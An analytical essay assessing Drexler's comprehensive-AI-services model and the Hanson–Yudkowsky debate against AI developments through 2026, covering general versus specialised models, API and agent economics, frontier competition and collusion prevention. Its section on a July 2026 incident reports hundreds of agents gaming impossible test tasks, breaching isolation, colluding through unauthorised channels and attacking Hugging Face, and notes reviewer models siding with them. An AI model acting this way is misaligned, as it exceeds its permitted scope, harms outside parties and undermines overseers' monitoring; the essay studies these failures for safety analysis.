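In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network architecture designed for translation that computes how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. Other developers then used it for general text, images and speech, and it became the standard architecture for language models. A developer can specialise such a model through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the desired work. Users can often get the same effect by describing the task in plain language.

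Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. He noted that one general technology now provided services including translation, conversation, answers to medical questions and programming. He also accepted that language models had considerably, though not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that a single general agent would be very complicated to build. He still thought his model described AI development well, because general models are easy to adapt to particular roles and developers were already combining them with other tools.

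He came close to the right idea in his 2019 report. He observed that translation systems learn from open-ended collections of text, and that wide knowledge of the world could make them better translators. He argued from this that a system can know a great deal and still keep to one narrow task. He did not foresee that training on text would make the same system good at so many other tasks.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, used an example to show how this change affects the cost of automation. If developers must spend $1 trillion to automate each task, they will automate the most profitable tasks first and take a long time to reach the rest. If they can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it to each task for $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but 100 tasks cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Once these developers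 can automate one task, they can soon automate nearly all of them. Barnett called this one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

The result depends heavily on the cost of adaptation. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, 100 tasks would cost $50.5 trillion, and automation would still spread gradually. Barnett's figures were only an illustration, and nobody has shown that real jobs are that cheap to automate once a general model exists. Barnett also noted that generality grows by degrees, with GPT-3 more general than GPT-2 and GPT-4 more general than GPT-3. He guessed that developers would need 100,000 to 10 billion times as much training compute to get from a model that can barely automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything people do.

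Barnett still expected specialised systems, but for a different reason than Drexler. Large general models are expensive to run, so once a model can do a job, its developer has an incentive to shrink it to the smallest version that does the job well enough. A translation service could then run on far less computing power than a model that manages a company. Specialisation would come at the end of development, and most specialised systems would be made from a few general models. They could therefore inherit the same faults, which would be much less likely if separate groups had trained them from scratch.

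### Who would have been more surprised?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same disagreement at much greater length, in blog posts from 2008, a live debate in 2011 and later essays up to 2013. The collected volume is about 700 pages long. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* identifies predictions in the volume on which the following 15 years had produced strong evidence. For each one, it assesses whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

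The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a large win for Hanson. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc and, narrowly, on whether AI would come before emulation. Hanson's lead came from his expectations that AI projects would share advances and that progress would need a lot of computing power. Neither expectation requires general ability to come from many specialised systems, so the overall score is not evidence for that idea.

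The reviewer leaned slightly towards Hanson on the value of human knowledge. Hanson had argued that ordinary humans would outcompete people with better brains who grew up isolated in a forest, because ordinary humans could draw on a whole civilisation's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the right architecture could do without much of that knowledge. He saw AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, as strong evidence for his view. Hanson replied that it was weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without human knowledge.

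Language models are much less narrow than AlphaGo Zero, and their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. The reviewer noted that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people with work on data, more than it credits for the architecture. If language models are a better guide to future general AI than AlphaGo Zero is, this slightly supports Hanson's view. The reviewer was unsure whether they are, and thought that neither man had been clear enough to claim victory.

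The two men also disagreed about how many important ideas separate today's AI from human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought it might take about ten, and perhaps only one or two. Hanson expected a few large insights and thousands of small ones from a big community of builders and users. The reviewer agreed with Hanson about the work involved, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as the product of many small improvements on GPT-3. But the reviewer thought Yudkowsky was closer to right if "few insights" meant that a simple architecture would be enough.

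### What readers disputed

Several readers thought the review was too kind to Hanson. One argued that his view implied that deep learning could not work at all, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering. This reader had good grounds, since another line that Davis quoted in 2022 shows Hanson calling it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. A different reader said that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using much more compute, which took a lot of engineering, and that the idea behind the transformer was very simple.

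Christiano took a similar position in the 2022 discussion under Jotto999's essay. He thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good and Hanson looked typical on whether AI would need separate engineering for each subject, but he did not think Yudkowsky had clearly won the whole debate. Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that general AI no longer seemed likely to be built like an F-35 fighter jet, from specialised modules made by different subcontractors.

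Yudkowsky's record on this question is harder to check than he has suggested. He later recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. He added that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued it would be. The reviewer searched the debate volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did write there that a machine able to replace a human researcher in biology would also be able to learn many other jobs. But he was predicting breadth, which a very complicated system could also have.

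Another reader objected to the whole exercise, distinguishing skill at predicting the future from the astrologer's skill at writing things that later look like correct predictions. If people still seriously dispute how to score a statement after the events, it may never have been a forecast. Davis had made a related point in 2022 about judging people by whose views made events less surprising. Someone who can argue well for a view can usually also explain afterwards why events fit it.

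These objections are strongest for the disputes about human knowledge and key insights, where each side can cite language models as evidence. Hanson's prediction about Cyc was still wrong, because he put two specific events in the wrong order.

Language models depend on human writing and improve through many small advances, as Hanson expected, but neither point is about how many systems do the work. A single network can learn from a whole library, and thousands of engineers can each make it slightly better. Hanson wrongly inferred from the small size of most innovations that the tools would also be small and specific.

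### Specialised and general models since 2024

Competition mathematics allows an unusually direct comparison between specialised and general systems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model was given that year's problems in ordinary English and scored 35, enough for a gold medal that year. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model. Google had given its model extra training and examples of good solutions, so it was a general system with some specialisation added, as Barnett had expected.

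Specialised systems still do well where the data look nothing like text, as PATHFINDER does in tracing neurons.

Parts of Drexler's design also appear in general systems. His 2019 report described a translation network with thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts had specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. Many large language models now work this way. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company released in January 2025, has 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of a word. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each request to either a fast model or one that reasons for longer. This is a simple form of Drexler's matching of tasks to services.

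But one developer trained all of R1's experts together as parts of a single network, and both models behind that router were general. Language models could already do many kinds of tasks before developers added routers and other tools. So the expectation that general ability would come from many task-focused systems has failed for the AI built so far. Drexler could still be right about much more advanced systems, if the largest projects need many different models working together.

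## Did AI arrive as services rather than autonomous agents?

AI arrived as both services and autonomous agents. Most customers pay for it by the request or by the month, much as Drexler described, but developers now also sell general agents that can work for hours with little supervision. Drexler made three claims that need to be judged separately. He expected developers to supply AI as bounded services, thought general agents offered "no compelling value", and argued that people could readily prevent AI systems from colluding.

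Drexler (2019) called his model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, so it is fair to compare most of the model with events. But he used "service" so broadly that he counted even the planning software inside a self-driving car, because it serves the car's other components. If every useful AI system is a service, the forecast can't fail. In his report, Drexler also described services more narrowly, as typically delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and events could have contradicted that description.

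### How a metered call works

Companies that build language models into their own products usually reach them through an API. A single call goes roughly like this:

1. The customer opens an account and receives a secret key that identifies it.
2. The customer's software sends a request with the key, the name of a model, the text to work on and a limit on the length of the reply.
3. The developer's server checks the key and the customer's usage limits, then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
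4. Chips that already hold the model's weights process the input and generate the reply one token at a time. The same chips usually handle many customers' requests at once.
5. Generation stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches the limit.
6. The server returns the text, counts the tokens in both directions and adds the charge to the customer's bill.

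If the developer charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token reply costs 1.35 cents, of which 0.6 cents is for the input and 0.75 cents is for the reply.

The call leaves the model's weights unchanged. To continue the conversation, the customer's software normally has to send the earlier messages again. This fits Drexler's distinction between learning and doing the work, which he thought people often missed when they compared AI with human learners. A person learns and works with the same brain, but a developer can do all the training beforehand and sell a product that doesn't learn at all.

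### Why one model serves many customers

Training a model is expensive, but copying a trained one costs almost nothing. If training costs *F*, each call costs *c* to run, and customers make *n* calls, the average cost of a call is *F*/*n* + *c*. With a training cost of $1 billion and a running cost of one cent per call, the average is $1.01 after a billion calls and two cents after 100 billion. A customer that trained its own model of the same size would have to pay the full $1 billion.

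Drexler applied the same reasoning to agents, using self-driving cars as his example. A thousand cars that share what they record gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and each bears a thousandth of the training cost. Supervision also costs less per car, because the fleet needs human advice only the first time one of its cars meets a common situation. Advising every car separately would be unaffordable. If developers promptly correct each new kind of error, any given car has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one that suffers it.

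His point about cost describes language models well, but his point about experience fits them less closely. They learned mostly from existing text, and contracts with business customers often forbid the developer to train on the customers' data.

Training costs can also be shared without metering. Many people pay a flat monthly subscription for a chatbot, and users of open-weight models run their own copies without paying the developer for each call. Both arrangements spread one training run over many users, but a developer that releases open weights has to recover its costs in some other way.

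### What customers pay

Revenue gives an idea of the size of this market, although none of the available figures is audited. Most are run rates, which scale sales over a recent period up to a full year, so they exceed actual annual sales when a company is growing. For example, a company whose monthly sales rose steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December would end the year with a run rate of $24 billion but actual sales of about $18 billion.

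OpenAI's revenue run rate was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The figures for 2026 are less certain. The Business Times reported over $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Less than seven weeks later, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure of almost $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Growth that fast would be extraordinary, so the two reports may use different measures. Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's run rate at over $65 billion in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

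Even if these numbers are far off, customers are spending tens of billions of dollars a year on access to models they don't own. The totals don't show how much of this spending is for short, bounded requests, because they combine metered calls, subscriptions and agents.

Drexler correctly expected developers to supply AI as bounded services, though this was a fairly safe forecast because cloud companies were already advertising "AI as a service" when he wrote. He wrongly expected specialised systems to provide most of these services, but a customer who needs a translation can still buy one without caring what else the model can do.

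### The case against general agents

When Drexler claimed that general agents offer "no compelling value", he was referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI) agents. He used the term AGI for a single system that has every ability it needs, pursues its own goals in the world and can improve itself to a superhuman level.

Drexler argued mainly that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. Companies and armies compete over the quality, reliability and cost of such work, and he saw nothing in that competition that required a machine with open-ended goals of its own. He also argued that no single job needs every ability, and that an automated development service could build anything new a customer wanted. A complete set of services would therefore provide whatever such a machine could.

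This last step is true almost by definition, because Drexler's services are comprehensive and include coordinating all the others. He wrote that anyone who thought an agent could do more had either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. The question is whether a collection of services would be as cheap and convenient as one general system. Drexler thought it would be better, because developers could test each part separately, reuse the parts that worked, and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. Those checks would be harder to apply to a single agent.

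He thought somebody would probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to fulfil an old dream. The report also calls general "agent-services" useful and treats stable agents that work on assigned tasks as one kind of service among many.

### How API calls become an agent

The agents that spread in 2025 and 2026 are mostly made from the same metered calls. A program sends a language model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a system for running code. The model replies with either a tool to run or a final answer. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

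Long tasks can use a lot of text because each call includes the record of earlier steps. If every step adds *k* tokens, the input over *n* steps totals *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, an agent that takes 100 steps processes about five million input tokens, though the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. At $3 per million, that input costs about $15, compared with less than a cent for the simple request described earlier. Developers reduce the cost by saving some of the processing between calls, but a long agent task still brings in much more revenue than a single answer.

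That gives sellers a strong reason to promote agents. Drexler's argument was about what buyers would gain from agents, and it doesn't remove that incentive for sellers.

### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

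| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The correction makes little difference to the trend. Even if GPT-5's value fell by the full 20 per cent, to 171 minutes, it would be about 49 times GPT-4's.

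Growth has also sped up. METR's January table implies that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found a longer doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The newest values are the least reliable. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't properly measure horizons above 16 hours.

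An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half of 12-hour tasks, so the figure doesn't mean it can safely take over a 12-hour job. METR's tests are also mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and in every test somebody else sets the agent a bounded task. The results show that agents have become useful for long assignments, which Drexler allowed for, but not that giving an agent open-ended goals has any benefit.

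Companies have adopted agents quickly, but the results are less clear. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These figures come from companies' own survey answers, so they are better evidence of demand than of value.

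### Is an agent still a service?

When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he thought people would probably develop general agents, even though services had made them less valuable. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful, unified agent would be better than a team of task-focused ones, and he attributed the ambition to build one partly to inertia and bragging rights.

One reader answered that an agent able to earn money with almost no supervision would be enormously valuable to its owner, even if it did nothing useful for the wider economy. Drexler had already described money-maximising agents as an especially difficult problem in his 2019 report, and said people may well build them.

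Kokotajlo made a broader objection in a 2023 discussion with Barnett, arguing that AI was becoming more unified than a reader of Drexler's report would have expected. He said three big laboratories each had one big model. All the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, and they all changed together when OpenAI updated the model. Kokotajlo thought that companies sold language models as services for business reasons and that the trend was towards agents.

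Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was less modular than Drexler had expected, but he disputed that it was on the way to acting as one entity. It made no long-term plans and its copies did not coordinate with one another, so he considered it the kind of bounded service Drexler had in mind. Its values could also vary with its instructions. He compared it to a human assistant, who can do many kinds of work without turning the labour market into one organisation. Kokotajlo replied that the copies had no rival factions only because they did so little on their own, and he doubted that different instructions would be enough to divide them later.

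Drexler can answer critics who cite agents as counterexamples by pointing to his definition, under which an agent used for one task is still providing a service. This is reasonable up to a point. An agent that spends a night repairing a program is providing a service, just as a builder who works unsupervised for a month is. But a customer can inspect everything a translation service produces, while an agent may take hundreds of actions that nobody reads. Whether the agent does only the task it was given matters more than whether it is called a service.

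Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value is *not yet tested*. The agents on sale are fixed models that developers replace with newer versions, not systems that redesign themselves to pursue their own goals. If he had predicted little demand for general agents of any kind, he would have been wrong.

### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

Drexler wanted people to use advanced AI to help solve AI safety. One objection was that nobody could trust the answers, even if several AI systems checked one another, because the systems might cooperate to deceive people. Drexler replied that people could readily avoid this by setting the systems up in the right way. His argument covers only systems that answer questions, and it assumes that developers can control what information the systems receive.

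He thought collusion would be easiest among a few similar systems with a shared history and shared aims. It would also be easier if they could watch one another's actions over many rounds, if they all knew they were in this position, and if some could succeed without the rest. To prevent collusion, he proposed using many different systems, some with opposing aims, each making a single decision without seeing most of what the others do. Any one critic should be able to spoil a collusive plan by exposing it.

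If ten critics each have an even chance of letting a misleading answer through, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). That chance rises to one in two if the critics are copies that always reach the same verdict. Adding critics therefore improves safety only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Drexler expected developers to create these conditions for ordinary practical reasons. Competing systems produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more errors. Developers would also naturally give each system only the information its task requires, and start it on each new problem without memories of the last.

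Drexler also considered a more extreme worry, that very intelligent systems might deduce one another's existence, reason in the same way and cooperate without communicating. He answered that systems capable of this would also deduce that other systems were unlike them, with different knowledge and perhaps the job of catching them, which would make collusion look risky.

### The Hugging Face incident

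In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete in the permitted way. Agents given these tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score, and some found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic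 scoring worked.

The agents' instructions clearly limited how they could solve their tasks, and the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Still, when the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been in contact for at least four hours soon joined it. Some agents even put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest.

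Agents in the group gave one another assignments and developed rules for sharing resources, but the group did not behave like a single agent. Its members sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in the test, and 1,200 of them, at most 6 per cent, joined the shared channel. This gives some support to Drexler's emphasis on controlling information, because cooperation was common among agents that had found the channel and the rest may never have known about it. But several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and there are similar reports about other companies' agents, so the incident was not a one-off.

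METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the period METR investigated and could remove non-public information from the report. METR said the removals did not matter to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Those agents made errors, some of which the investigators were slow to notice. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher suggested that it might have arisen because OpenAI trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

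### Were the conditions in place?

| Drexler's condition for disrupting collusion | The July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| Many systems, all of which must cooperate | Many agents, but a small group could start and others could join later |
| One defector can spoil the plan | Agents that refused could stay out, but the others carried on |
| Different histories and opposing aims | About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one model, and most wanted the same thing, a passing score |
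| Single decisions that others mostly can't see | The agents worked for days and could read one another's messages |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | The messages told each agent what the others were doing |

The agents met Drexler's condition about numbers only in a literal sense and did not meet the others. They also used tools to act in the world, whereas his argument was about systems that answer questions. His claim that collusion won't arise under his conditions therefore remains untested, but the incident is fairly good evidence for his list of dangers, because nearly everything he thought would help systems collude was present.

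The evidence counts strongly against Drexler's claim that collusion among AI systems can "readily" be avoided. He assumed that developers could control what information reached each system, but OpenAI tried to do so and failed. He also expected developers to choose varied systems for practical reasons, but here practical reasons favored similar ones. Once a company has paid to train one model, the cheapest way to get a thousand agents is to run a thousand copies, so the economics that make AI a good service business also tend to make the agents alike.

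The other 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the presence of a second model did not prevent cooperation. This is weak evidence about how much variety among models would help, because the same company had trained both and neither was assigned to oppose the other.

The investigation had the same problem. METR found that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents it used as reviewers often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that its reviewers had lied, but it could not rule it out, and the same model had taken part in the attack. Drexler's design would call for reviewers from a different source, and in the 2023 discussion one of Barnett's readers suggested having one company's model check another's.

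The incident also weakens one of Drexler's arguments for why services would stay within bounds. Drexler held that the more strongly developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less effort it will spend on anything else. This holds only if the measure of success matches the task. The task in OpenAI's test was impossible, but the agents might still obtain a passing score, and they went far outside their instructions looking for one. Drexler knew that training could go wrong in this way. His report describes a system with internet access that learns to move as much money as possible into chosen accounts, and might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices.

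Kokotajlo's side of the 2023 argument looks stronger after July 2026, because hundreds of copies worked together even though they had different tasks and therefore different instructions. The conflicts and the refusal still give Barnett's side some support, as does the fact that the agents had much the same goal. Copies with opposing assignments might behave differently, which the incident did not test.

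Drexler had hoped that people could use comparable AI systems to contain a dangerous one. Copies of the same model may do a poor job of containing one another, so the number of independently trained models is a better measure of protection than the number of agents running, which is far larger.

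## Did many developers stay near the frontier?

Many developers have stayed near the frontier, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place since early 2023. In September 2026, eight companies had a public model within roughly half a year's progress of the best one. Drexler's hope of using AI systems of comparable ability to contain a dangerous one depends on several developers having strong models.

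### Would improvements stay inside one project?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, as part of a larger dispute over whether AI progress would be local, building up inside one project, or collective, spread across many firms that learn and buy from one another. Both expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow very fast. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could leave everyone else behind in weeks or even hours, while Hanson thought the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together.

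Yudkowsky started from the AI research of the day, in which nearly every design he heard about at conferences was different. He found it hard to imagine any two of them exchanging what they had learned. Nobody could buy a standard package of machine knowledge and plug it into a new system. Chess programmers had databases of past games, but could use them only as raw material.

He expected even AIs with the same design to have trouble sharing what they learned. If two of them saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concept of it, whatever they learned about apples afterwards would build on different concepts. Their thoughts would in effect be written in different languages. He thought that as AIs became more sophisticated, sharing would get harder before it got easier, and that it might not get easier before takeoff.

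Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to design improvements. He argued that an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to another AI with different code, so each project would keep the benefits of its own discoveries, and those benefits would compound.

Hanson thought the variety only showed that the field was young. New technologies usually appear in many forms before one becomes standard and later looks obvious. His examples of forgotten alternatives included steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail. As people find out what works, the popular designs attract more users and become harder to displace. He also said that visionaries tend to pursue incompatible ideas, while companies that sell software try much harder to follow common standards. Once AI designs converged, knowledge and improvements could pass between projects.

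*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged Hanson clearly right about both knowledge and improvements. AI developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text, and adapting a language model to handle pictures isn't enormously difficult. Developers can even average the weights of two image generators that were fine-tuned differently and get a sensible combination of both.

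That last example is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging works well when both models descend from the same parent, but it is usually useless when two networks learned separately from different random starting points, because a number in the same position has a different function in each. Yudkowsky was right that independent learners store knowledge in incompatible forms, but wrong to think this would stop them from sharing it. Language models can exchange knowledge as ordinary text, which any of them can produce and learn from.

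The reviewer conceded one point to Yudkowsky, that in 2023 people did all the exchanging because AI systems were not independent enough to do it themselves. That is no longer true. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 passed one another tens of thousands of messages and files.

Hanson expected designs to converge and improvements to spread, and both happened during the period when people did most AI research. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with a later stage, when an AI does the research itself, and events since 2020 provide much less evidence about that stage.

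### How knowledge moves between developers

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer is the clearest case of knowledge spreading by publication, since it gave future competitors the design they built their products on. Leading American developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety.

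Secrecy has not kept developers ahead of their rivals for long, partly because rivals can see from a successful product what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but did not publish the method. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, 130 days later, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

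Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. They can't legally take their employer's code, but they will remember which expensive experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025, which released its Inkling models in July 2026. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

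Shared tools spread improvements without anyone revealing a secret. Most developers use the same few programming frameworks and buy chips from Nvidia, although Google designs its own. The reviewer of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate traced the deep learning boom to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose creators wrote their code to run on graphics chips. When Nvidia sells a faster chip, all of its customers benefit, which is the kind of collective progress Hanson had in mind.

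A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then used them to fine-tune a small Meta model, all for less than $600. The fine-tuned model resembled OpenAI's more in style than in ability, but distillation works better when the answers include detailed reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Alibaba and Meta models on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning that R1 had produced, and the models became much better at mathematics. This transferred ability between models from different companies and with different designs, which Yudkowsky had thought would be very difficult.

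AI companies usually forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor, but they struggle to enforce the rule. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, also makes it harder to count independent models, because the new model can pick up the other's mistakes and habits. Having models from two companies may then give less protection against a shared fault than having two models trained independently.

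### Only three companies have led

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models that took different tests can be compared. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, fixed at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

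GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch counted 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026. None of them led for as long as 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks. The Decoder's news report *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but in most of those changes no new company took a rival's place for long, and in many a company overtook its own model.

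A count by company shows this. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 also contain 17 leaders after GPT-4:

| Company | Leading models after GPT-4 | Days in first place, 29 February 2024 to 1 September 2026 | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 668 | 73 per cent |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 23 per cent |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 4 per cent |

Of the 17 changes in the leading model, nine put a different company in the lead, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced one of its own models. The seven-week figure therefore reflects how often OpenAI releases models as much as how quickly rivals catch up. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led for three long spells of 200, 216 and 180 days, separated by two Google leads that each lasted about three weeks or less.

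Narrow leads on the index mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the earlier edition and 0.8 points behind it in September. Neither model had changed, but Epoch had added new results and refitted the index. Each model's score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. Epoch notes that several leads would have lasted longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

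The September ranking is also out of date at the top. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' announcements, lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three Gemini 4 models. The same three companies released all five models within ten days in November.

### More developers now catch up within a year

The same Epoch data can show how many developers reached a given level after someone else had shown it was possible:

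| Model | ECI score | Other developers with an equal or higher score within a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | Anthropic |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta, Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

The rise from one to six to nine probably exaggerates the trend. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead at release, while GPT-5 was only 2.5 points above the previous leader, so it was easier to match. Epoch's table also has no score for Gemini Ultra, which Google released in February 2024 to compete with GPT-4. Still, nine companies in one year is a large number, and one of them had existed for less than two years.

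The number of developers near the frontier depends on the cutoff. On 1 September 2026, eight companies had a model within eight points of the leader: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. A year earlier there were five, and DeepSeek missed the cutoff by a tiny fraction of a point. Mistral, a French company, was close to the leaders in early 2024 but had fallen 20 points behind by September 2026.

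All eight companies are American or Chinese. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Several companies in each country can therefore replace one another as suppliers, but a government elsewhere that wants a frontier model has to buy access from abroad or accept a weaker model.

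The expectation that many groups would be capable of advanced AI research has held in part. Drexler pictured independent groups in companies and universities. Companies have developed this capability, and new ones are still joining them, but no university is close to training a frontier model.

### Early arguments for openness

In 2015, some of the people who would later lead the field wanted to spread AI widely. In its founding statement that December, OpenAI said AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. It promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world.

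Bostrom was more cautious in a 2017 paper, Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development. He thought openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably good. He thought openness about source code and research would also help at first, because more people could use and improve the technology, but it could leave several developers almost level just as advanced AI arrived. In a race that close, a developer might have no time for safety methods that caused a delay.

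OpenAI and Bostrom both assumed openness would spread AI, but they disagreed about whether that was desirable. By Bostrom's reasoning, having many developers near the frontier is not necessarily safer than having one leader with some time to spare.

OpenAI soon became less open. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, then released it nine months later. From 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. It released open weights again in August 2025, but not those of its best model. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, scored 140.7, while GPT-5, which came out two days later, scored 150.

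### How far behind are open weights?

Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period it did the following:

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. It looked back for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. It counted the days between the two dates.

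To decide what was "significantly better", Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. The average lag was four months by this test, and six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright.

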